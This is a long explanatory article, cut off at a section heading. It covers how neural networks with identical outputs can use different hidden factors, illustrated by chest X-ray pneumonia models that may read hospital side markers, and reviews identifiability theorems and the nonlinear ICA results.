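# Why neural networks with the same outputs can rely on different hidden factors, and how to tell whether a medical-imaging model reads disease

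## What training fixes in a network and what it leaves open

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The examples specify the correct output for each image but not how the network should compute it. Two networks can therefore give the same answers using different internal quantities, and a medical-imaging network can score well by detecting traces of a hospital's equipment or routines instead of disease. Machine-learning researchers, statisticians and radiologists have studied this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and underdetermination (when the available data fit several incompatible accounts equally well). It matters in medicine because equipment and routines vary between hospitals, while the signs of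 a disease mostly stay the same.

### A good score and a metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On X-rays of other patients from the same two hospitals, it reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

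After outside review, the researchers added a rule that ignores the image and ranks each patient by the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. The rule reached an AUC of 0.861. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. About nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the other images came from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to correctly order most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. That knowledge doesn't help within a single hospital, where the network's own AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

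An X-ray contains plenty of information about which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its heat maps lit up over a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Doctors need these markers. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites a case in which doctors operated on the wrong side of a premature baby's chest because the X-ray had no side marker.

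The study doesn't settle whether the pneumonia network relies on the lung or the token. The heat maps came from the network that identifies hospitals, a detail that gets lost in retelling. Bell and Wang (2024), for example, in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, attribute the use of the token to the pneumonia model. The evidence does show that the token identifies the hospital and the hospital predicts the label, so a pneumonia network could benefit from using the token. It could also identify the hospital without it, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided each image were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Covering up the token would therefore not remove the information about the hospital. The evidence is more direct for COVID-19 models, because DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for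 radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped side markers between images and found that the predictions changed.

The question remains for newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple classifier built on MedCLIP, a model already trained on large collections of medical images and text, using Spanish chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.875 for collapsed lung, though only 82 of the 21,770 test images were positive. The images from one make of scanner also have an "R" marker in the corner. The researchers saw signs of a shortcut but could not tell whether it was the scanner's noise or the marker.

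### Weights, loss and the held-out test

The reason training allows this is visible in the formulas. In the simplest kind of network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the pixel values $x_i$ and passes it through a fixed curve $\sigma$, and the output unit does much the same with the hidden units:

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big),\qquad p=s\Big(\sum_j v_jh_j+c\Big)$$

$p$ is the predicted probability of pneumonia, and $s$ is a curve that keeps $p$ between 0 and 1. The adjustable numbers $w$, $v$, $b$ and $c$ are the network's parameters, loosely called its weights. The $h_j$ are hidden factors, which are quantities the network computes between input and output. A combination of several units can also be a hidden factor. The input-output mapping is the rule that gives $p$ for every possible image $x$. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues uses a standard design called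 DenseNet-121, which stacks many such layers, and has 6,963,081 parameters.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number for how far the predictions are from the labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[y_k\log p_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if image $k$ has the pneumonia label and 0 if it doesn't. The training program takes a small batch of images, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower $L$, moves it a little, and repeats. The $h_j$ do not appear in $L$. Nothing in the formula compares a hidden factor with a cloudy patch in the lung, or with anything else a radiologist would recognise.

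Training also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights, the order of the data and other random elements. Medical networks often start from weights already trained on everyday photographs, as this one did. The seed then determines only the remaining random elements, such as the initial weights of any newly added layers and the order of the images.

A held-out test uses examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source. The pneumonia study put 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training, 10% into a tuning set and 20% into the test, and stopped training when the loss on the tuning set had not improved for three passes through the data. This guards against overfitting, where a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. It does not guard against the token, because all three groups come from the same hospitals. If the token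 goes with pneumonia in the training images, it also does in the test images, and a network that uses it scores higher. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.815 at Indiana University's hospitals.

### Hinton's remark to doctors

Geoffrey Hinton's *Deep Learning* (2018), a Viewpoint in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, explained to physicians how neural networks learn. Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, observed that fitting the same network to the same data again from different initial weights produces different intermediate features. Training only has to find some set of hidden factors that connects the inputs to the outputs, and that set need not be the correct one.

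He did not offer this as a reason to hold back. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he wrote a "2" on a piece of paper and asked what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he said, he can show them a two that has none of them. In his view, radiologists are in the same position with their diagnoses. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an explanation for a network's output. It does less to answer the worry about the token, because a person who can't explain what makes a 2 a 2 is still judging it by looking at the 2 itself.

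Experiments support the observation about refitting. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) changed only the random initial weights and got networks with similar accuracy but substantially different intermediate representations. What this means for a patient depends on how the representations differ.

### Different insides, different cues

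Suppose X-rays differ only in whether the lung is cloudy and whether the token is present. In the training hospitals, every pneumonia patient has a cloudy lung and a token, and every healthy patient has neither. Now take three networks. Network A has a hidden unit that detects cloudiness, and its output copies that unit. Network B has one unit for "cloudy with token" and another for "cloudy without token", and its output is their sum. Network C has a unit that detects the token, and its output copies that unit.

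| Image | In the available data? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lung, token | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear lung, no token | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy lung, no token | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear lung, token | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B give the same output for every possible image, including images no hospital has ever produced. They differ only internally, so no test on patients could tell them apart, and patients would do equally well with either. A and C give the same outputs on all the available data but differ on some other images. For example, C gives the wrong answer for a pneumonia patient if the technician forgot the token, while A is still correct.

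A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict the label, whatever its origin. We can say that a model *uses* a cue if changing only that cue can change the output. By this definition, which cues a model uses depends only on its mapping, so A and B use the same ones. Only the difference between A and C bears directly on whether a model reads disease. The hidden factors matter indirectly, because examining them may help to show which mapping a network has. But they can mislead, as in B, where two units respond to the token although it doesn't affect the output.

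Real networks can differ internally while computing the same mapping, and they can also differ in the mapping itself. The easiest way to change a network's insides without changing its mapping is to renumber the hidden units and move their weights with them. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, this is really the same network, and the values of individual weights are often arbitrary. The notes add that training can also reach solutions that generalise better or worse, which means their mappings must differ. Bell and Wang write that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one they get. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

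Retraining a network from a new seed may therefore change its internal arrangement, the cues it uses, or both, and comparing hidden factors alone won't show which. Some of the differences are only in the order and scale of the units. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* corrected for these differences and found that networks trained on the same dataset were closer to each other than to networks trained on different ones. In other cases the cues seem to change. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* retrained one network 50 times to see how much its importance scores varied, and attributed such variation to the random initial weights, which allow a network to settle on one or another of several informative inputs.

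### Disease evidence, confounders and shortcuts

Disease evidence is a cue that appears in the image because the disease changed the body, such as the cloudy patch of a pneumonia. A confounder is a variable other than the disease, such as scanner, hospital or patient age, that correlates with the label and affects the image. A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label that does not come from the disease's effect on the body and may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a trained model's use of a spurious correlation to make predictions.

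The literature often uses these terms more loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as terms for one phenomenon. Keeping them separate is useful because they require different checks. A confounder can be found in hospital records and a spurious correlation in a dataset, but finding a shortcut requires examining the trained model. In the 2018 study, the hospital was a confounder and the token's association with pneumonia was spurious, but it remained unclear whether the pneumonia network used that association as a shortcut.

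In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts often do fail in new settings, but this is a poor way to define them because some can keep working. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the beam passed through the chest, in X-rays from other hospitals. A COVID-19 model could rely on either and still pass a test at those hospitals.

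Chest drains are a hard case for the definitions. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors let it out through a tube that is easy to see on later X-rays. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that popular datasets often include images taken after treatment. The tube is therefore correlated with the pneumothorax label. The usual statistical definition, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) repeats, counts a correlation as spurious if it is a coincidence or the work of an outside variable. This correlation is neither, because the disease led to the treatment and the treatment put the tube there. The tube still isn't disease evidence, because it got into the image through a doctor's decision and not through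 what the disease did to the lung. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, a model that looks for tubes might clear the patients whose pneumothorax nobody has treated yet.

Age is harder to classify because many diseases are more common in old people, and that association will probably hold at other hospitals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) includes age, along with sex and race, among the attributes that can act as unintended predictors in medical images. But a chest can look old without being diseased. A model that raises its score for every old patient may rank a healthy 85-year-old above a 30-year-old with early pneumonia, and a doctor who has already allowed for the patient's age will count it twice. Age also does little to separate diseased patients from healthy ones on a ward where everyone is old.

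A scanner artefact, by contrast, has no biological link to disease. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network identified the department correctly for every test image. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the manufacturer as a cue for the disease. The researchers had not known to look for this confounder and noticed the inverted colours only when they went through images by hand.

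### Spurious for what purpose

These verdicts all assume that the model is meant to detect disease the patient has now, and some of them change when it has a different purpose. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a model that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. Many of the women who later fall ill may have no tumour yet, so the model has to use risk factors, and traces of age are a legitimate cue. A chest drain is a good cue for a researcher retrieving old pneumothorax cases from an archive. Even the portable scanner might help forecast which patients will do badly, since Mount Sinai used portable scans for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. For diagnosis, however, Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relied on the portable scanner might generalise well and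 still have little clinical value.

Bell and Wang give an example from outside medicine. The brightness of the night predicts the tide fairly well because both follow the phase of the moon, though neither causes the other. They also reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". Only 12 used a causal definition. Others called a correlation spurious because it does not generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a human would not use (53), and a paper could count more than once. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer or user intends.

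People choose what a medical-imaging model is for, but once they have written down that purpose, including which patients the model will see and whether before or after treatment, it is a question of fact whether a cue serves it. A label such as "pneumothorax" specifies none of this. Whether a model should use the side marker also depends on its purpose. Software that checks whether a technician has put the marker on the correct side should read it. But if the software has to work out the side when the marker is missing, a model that learned to read markers would fail on every image that needed it.

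## Proofs that one mapping allows many sets of hidden factors

In the side-marker example, Networks A and B gave the same output for every image, although their hidden units detected different things. For the simplest networks, there is a complete mathematical description of how much the hidden units can differ without changing the output.

### A sum computed in two ways

Suppose a network has to add two measurements from an X-ray, $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is the cloudiness of the left lung and $x_2$ that of the right. If we leave out the curve $\sigma$ for now, each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum and the network is linear. One solution has the hidden factors $(x_1,\ x_2)$ and the readout weights $(1,\ 1)$, where the readout is the step from the hidden units to the output. Another has the hidden factors $(x_1+x_2,\ x_1-x_2)$ and the readout weights $(1,\ 0)$. Both give the correct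 sum for every pair of numbers, but only the first network has a unit for the left lung alone. The second has a unit for the difference between the lungs, which has no effect on its output.

To generalise this, write the weights into the hidden layer as a matrix $W_1$ and the readout weights as a matrix $W_2$, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$. Then take any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo:

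$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),\qquad\text{here with } Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden factors change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, the readout changes to compensate, and the output stays the same. There are infinitely many such $Q$. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that statisticians have long had the same difficulty with factor models, which explain many measurements by a few underlying quantities. They call it the rotation problem.

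The same $Q$ gives a linear counterpart of Network B, in which both units respond to the token but the output doesn't. If the inputs are cloudiness $c$ and token $t$, and the output is $c$, then the hidden factors $(c+t,\ c-t)$ with readout $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ produce that output.

### What changes with ReLU units

Most image networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit's sum, usually the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes much of the freedom to mix hidden units. A network with hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ can output their sum, which is 1 for the input $(-3,\ 1)$ and 0 for $(-3,\ -1)$. The mixed units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ are both zero for both inputs, so no readout of them can produce different outputs for the two inputs.

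Every ReLU network still allows two kinds of change that preserve its outputs, which are reordering units, as described earlier, and rescaling them. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $a$, a unit's incoming weights can be multiplied by $a$ if its outgoing weights are divided by $a$. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ orderings and $d$ free scaling factors for a layer of $d$ units, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. These changes matter little for interpretation because each unit still detects what it did before, with only its position in the layer or the strength of its response changed.

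Some changes are less innocent. Consider two networks with two hidden units each, both computing $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Rescaling a unit never changes the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. These products are 1 and 2 in the first network and 4 and −1 in the second, so no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. The second network has a unit that counts against the diagnosis, and the first does not. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the general rule that if the incoming weights of two units are positive multiples of each other, only their combined contribution affects the output, and it can be divided between them in any way. Similarly, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights, including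 ones that make it detect the token very well.

Ramakrishnan also gives a stranger pair, built on the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

For the input $(0,0)$, both networks output −6, but the first network's three hidden units are all zero, while the second's are 2, 1 and 1. The two networks would look like opposites to anyone who checked which units were active. Yet their outputs match for every input, because subtracting the second formula from the first leaves $(x_1+x_2-2)-(x_1+1)-(x_2+1)+4$, which is always zero.

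### An elephant in the hidden layer

For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of weights that minimise the training error. The weights are optimal exactly when

$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx}$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ records how the inputs vary together in the training data and $\Sigma_{yx}$ how the correct outputs vary with them. Only the product $W_2W_1$ appears in the condition. Braun and colleagues then sorted the directions in which an input can vary into relevant ones, which help to predict the output; irrelevant ones, which occur in the data but don't help; and unobserved ones, which never occur. For the training inputs $X$, the hidden factors of any optimal network have the form

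$$H=Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{T}X+\Gamma_1P_iX$$

The data determine $S$ and $V$, which describe the best-fitting linear rule, and $P_i$, which picks out the irrelevant directions. $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. $\Gamma_1$ is almost as free, because it can add irrelevant information to the hidden layer as long as the readout can still cancel it.

To show how free that is, the researchers took a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a family tree, and chose optimal weights that make the items form the outline of an elephant when plotted by their hidden factors. The usual way to describe such a layout is a similarity matrix, $H^TH$, which compares the hidden factors of every pair of inputs. In the elephant network, this matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the family tree.

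Part of the freedom comes from directions that the training data don't cover, where the networks' mappings can differ too. In the token example, cloudiness and the token always varied together in the training images, so a linear network is optimal on those images as long as its total weights on the two cues sum to 1. It can put all of that weight on either cue.

But unobserved directions are not the whole explanation. Braun and colleagues also looked at the optimal networks whose overall rule $W_2W_1$ is as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries. All of these compute exactly the same mapping, for unobserved inputs as well, and their hidden factors have just as much freedom. (In the token example, this smallest rule puts a weight of one half on each cue. Smallness is no guarantee of disease evidence.)

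Minimising the sum of all squared weights, $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, removes most of this freedom. For the network that adds two numbers, the solution with hidden factors $(x_1,\ x_2)$ scores $2+2=4$, and the one with $(x_1+x_2,\ x_1-x_2)$ scores $4+1=5$. Removing the unused difference from the second solution lowers its score to 3. Shrinking the remaining incoming weights slightly and enlarging the readout to compensate lowers it to the minimum, $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. The best network therefore carries only the sum, either in one unit or spread over both, since rotating the hidden layer does not change the score.

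Braun and colleagues proved this in general. The networks with the smallest weights all have the same similarity matrix and differ only by rotations and reflections. The same is true of networks that minimise the hidden activity $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2$ together with the readout weights, though their similarity matrix is usually different. In the family-tree task, minimising the weights gives a matrix that mixes the tree with the statistics of the inputs, while minimising hidden activity and readout weights gives one that follows the tree.

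### Noise in the weights and noise in the image

Few people would choose an elephant network, but a good test score doesn't exclude one. Braun and colleagues asked which practical demands would. If random noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$ disturbs the input, the output changes by $W_2W_1\xi$, and the expected loss becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

Again, only the product of the layers appears. Grain in an X-ray affects the outputs of two networks with the same mapping in the same way, whatever their hidden layers do, so requiring robustness to grain can select a mapping but not a set of hidden factors. Neither can requiring low error on new images, because that error is measured by comparing outputs with labels. Braun and colleagues proved that even the networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can have arbitrary hidden geometry.

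Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the layers. Suppose a hidden unit computes $a(x_1+x_2)$ and the readout multiplies it by $1/a$. An error $\varepsilon$ in the readout weight changes the output by $\varepsilon a(x_1+x_2)$, which is large if $a$ is large. Errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ in the incoming weights change it by $(\delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2)/a$, which is large if $a$ is small. There is a best value in between. A unit that carries the useless difference $x_1-x_2$ does harm as well, since any error in its readout weight of zero lets the difference leak into the output. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss for $P$ training examples is

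$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+\text{constant}\right)$$

and the networks that minimise it are exactly those with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights, whose similarity matrix the data determine.

The proofs cover only linear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments with ReLU networks of 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, they rearranged a trained network's hidden factors for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image, though its exact outputs may have changed. In a stricter experiment with eight random starts, they rescaled units, duplicated units while halving their outgoing weights, or added units with no outgoing weight. The altered networks had the same test error as the originals, both without noise and with noise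 added to the inputs. When noise was added to the weights, all three kinds of altered network got worse faster than the originals, although those with duplicated units lost less because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. A fourth alteration, which changed only the weights for input directions absent from the training data, made the networks sensitive to input noise because that noise contains those directions.

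These results show that strange hidden factors are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. The digit network's similarity matrix was orderly after training, before the elephants were added. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights may explain why separate networks often resemble each other, and they call this a bias of the method, not a general principle. Retraining experiments are needed to measure how much trained networks differ in practice. An orderly network isn't necessarily medically sound, because a network that relies only on the token can also have small, noise-resistant weights.

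### When the outputs do determine the network

Other theorems show that a network's outputs can determine its internal structure. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel (1993) studied networks of any depth whose units use the S-shaped curve tanh. They proved that knowing the output for every possible input is generally enough to determine the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. Units in the same layer can swap places, and a unit can reverse the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights, because $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$.

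The theorem has conditions:

- No weight is zero.
- Within a layer, the thresholds (the $b_j$ of the earlier formula) are non-zero and differ in absolute value.
- If one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator. The cut-off depends on the size of the layer.

The first two exclude obvious counterexamples. If all weights are zero, the output is constant whatever the architecture. If two units have identical incoming weights and thresholds, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, as in the $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ pair.

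The third condition comes from the method of proof. Fefferman and Markel let the input take complex values, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer unit with incoming weight $w$ lie on a line at equal distances of $2\pi/|w|$, so their spacing gives the size of the weight and their position gives the threshold. The poles of the second layer pile up around each of these poles in a new pattern, and so on through the network, so the number of levels gives the depth. If two patterns merged, they could look like a single pattern, just as the odd and even numbers together make up all the whole numbers. The condition on ratios rules this out.

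A medical network fails these requirements in several ways. A hospital has a finite number of images, but knowing the complete mapping would require knowing the exact output even for images no scanner could produce. Large networks may also contain duplicate units or units that contribute nothing, which the conditions exclude. DenseNet-121, the design used in the pneumonia study, also uses ReLU units, which have no poles.

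Proofs for ReLU networks instead use the creases where a unit switches on or off. With one hidden layer, the result is nearly as strong as for tanh. Ramakrishnan proved that the networks whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling are dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to any given network. The oddities shown above are exceptions. With two hidden layers, the exceptions make up a nonzero fraction of weight settings. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. They found that, for typical weights, the outputs fail to determine the network in just three cases, recognisable from the signs of the second layer's weights and thresholds. A second-layer unit's weights and threshold may all be negative, so that it never switches on; they may all be positive, so that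 it never switches off; or every second-layer unit may have a positive weight from the same first-layer unit and negative values everywhere else. Their formula implies that with two hidden layers of five units each, the outputs determine between 84% and 92% of weight settings up to reordering and rescaling.

Deeper networks seem more likely to have weights that can vary continuously, beyond simple rescaling, without changing the mapping. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, drew 5,000 random sets of initial weights for each of several designs and counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the mapping. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, the network probably has no such extra freedom. With five inputs and five units per layer, 25% of networks reached the maximum with three hidden layers and 1% with five. With fifteen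 inputs and fifteen units per layer, the figures were 66% and 5%. The method can underestimate the count, and these networks were untrained and tiny, so the percentages are not estimates for a hospital's model. Checking neighbouring layers in pairs does not show whether a whole network is identifiable, meaning that its outputs fix its weights up to reordering and rescaling. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every such pair is identifiable but the whole is not.

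If two networks meet the conditions of Fefferman and Markel's uniqueness theorem and their hidden units differ by more than order and sign, the networks must give different outputs for some input, though possibly only for one that no patient will ever produce.

### Latent causes and unlabelled images

One mapping can allow many sets of hidden factors. One might try to avoid this problem by looking from the start for the latent causes that produced the image, such as the severity of the disease, the patient's build and the X-ray exposure. Many methods try to find these causes from images alone, without labels, and usually assume that the causes are statistically independent of each other.

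Knowing that the hidden causes are independent is not enough to identify them. Suppose two independent causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each have a standard bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Then $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and have standard Gaussian distributions. A model with these mixtures as its causes predicts exactly the same images with the same frequencies.

When causes combine linearly, a method that looks for independence can rule out wrong mixtures of them unless the causes are Gaussian. For example, if two independent causes each range evenly between 0 and 1, their sum can be 2 only when both are 1, which forces their difference to be 0. The sum and the difference are therefore dependent, so the method can reject them. But bodies and scanners don't produce images linearly, and a non-linear model can stretch each cause into a Gaussian, rotate, and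 then stretch back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that without further structure there are infinitely many solutions with independent components. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from this result.

Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem for neural networks that learn "disentangled" representations, which have a separate factor for each cause. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) shows that for any set of two or more independent causes, infinitely many alternative models give the same distribution of images. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that changing a single true cause changes every factor in the alternative model. A representation that separates the causes in one model must therefore mix those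 in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even an infinite number of images wouldn't reveal which model is correct, because both predict the same images.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, which real images are not. According to the commentary, a particular method may find the true causes in practice because it happens to favor the kind of structure the world has. Its success would then depend on that preference, and the images alone can't confirm that the preference is the right one.

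Identifying the causes requires additional information. The best-studied kind is an auxiliary variable, which is recorded with each image and changes how the causes are distributed. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives a time index, a segment label and an experimental condition as examples. In the earlier example with two Gaussian causes, the variable could be the hospital ward. If $z_1$ is disease severity and its variance is 1 on the first ward and 4 on the second, while $z_2$ is distributed the same way on both, then the two mixtures have a covariance of $(4-1)/2=1.5$ on the second ward, so they are not independent there. Only the original causes are independent on both wards, so anyone who knows which ward each image came from can rule out the mixtures.

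Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general version in 2020. According to *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), they showed that the observations determine each cause up to a transformation of its own scale if the causes follow a sufficiently rich family of distributions given the auxiliary variable. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists other ways to identify the causes, including measurements over time and interventions that change the causes.

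Recent work has mostly widened what counts as an auxiliary variable. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* relies only on knowing which recordings come from the same physical system. The medical counterpart would be knowing which images came from the same machine, without knowing anything about the machine. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) uses directly observed causes to help identify the rest. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) deals with causes that depend on each other because both follow a third variable, as when sicker patients go to the hospital with the older scanner. It gives each cause its own auxiliary variable and requires that no other cause or auxiliary variable would improve the prediction of that cause.

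This is somewhat encouraging for confounders that nobody has thought to record, because the auxiliary variable doesn't have to be the confounder itself. A scan date or ward number might do. But the variable has to shift the distributions of the causes in different enough ways, and the other assumptions must hold too. Nobody can fully confirm this from the images. Even if the method succeeds completely, it returns unnamed factors, and somebody still has to work out which one is the disease.

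### Is a rotated code the same code?

A sceptic could reply that much of this is only a difference in notation. On this view, two networks that hold the same information have the same hidden factors even if one stores it in rotated form, just as a map turned by 45 degrees is still the same map.

For some claims this is right. A linear readout $w$ of the hidden factors $h$ gives the same answer after a rotation $R$ if the readout rotates too, since $w^Th=(Rw)^T(Rh)$. Distances and angles between images don't change either. If a researcher trains a simple classifier on the hidden layer and finds that it can name the hospital, the same will be true of every rotated version. (The classifier does need retraining. When Braun and colleagues let the weights of a linear network wander through the set of optimal solutions, a readout fitted at the beginning soon failed, although the network's output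 never changed.)

Claims about single units are another matter. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* imagines someone announcing that unit 37 represents Nonna Anna's face. If an equivalent network exists in which no single unit does, the page argues, finding the face in one place was the luck of the starting weights. The argument has full force for linear networks. It is weaker for ReLU and tanh networks, where a rotation normally changes the mapping and the individual units have a better claim to be special. Other function-preserving changes remain, however, and different claims survive different ones:

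| Change that preserves the mapping | Linear readouts, after refitting | Distances between images | What each unit detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | same | same | same, under a new number |
| Rescaling ReLU units | same | different | same, at a new strength |
| Rotation (linear networks) | same | same | different |
| Other invertible $Q$ (linear networks) | same | usually different | usually different |
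| Adding a unit the output ignores | new ones can appear | usually different | same for the old units |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on linear readouts. If we add a token detector with an outgoing weight of zero, a classifier trained on the hidden layer will find the token, even though the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. A rotation can't produce that result, so the two networks aren't just the same code in a different orientation. People who explain a single network by tracing its circuits face a related problem with rival explanations.

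Measures of similarity between networks don't remove this ambiguity either. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) applied rescalings and reorderings that provably leave a network's function unchanged, then compared the hidden layers before and after. None of the eight standard measures that returned a value showed that the two versions were exactly equivalent.

Armenta proposes working with a table that the mapping does determine. Near almost any image, a ReLU network behaves like a linear formula, with a slope for each pixel and a constant. Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value and adding a column for the constant gives the table, whose rows add up to the network's outputs. Any two networks that compute the same function near that image have the same table there, apart from exceptional inputs, even if their architectures differ. The slopes describe the effect of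 small changes to a pixel, so they are less informative about a metal token, which is either present or absent. Being uniquely determined also doesn't always make the table more useful. In Armenta's comparison on AlexNet, an older image classifier, ordinary hidden factors were better than the table at spotting deliberately manipulated images with five of six detection methods.

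## Why the same images can support disease evidence or a confounder

In the side-marker example, Networks A and C agreed on all the available images, although one relied on the lung and the other on the marker. The number of such rival mappings that fit a dataset depends on which patients it includes and how they came to be included.

### Many models with one score

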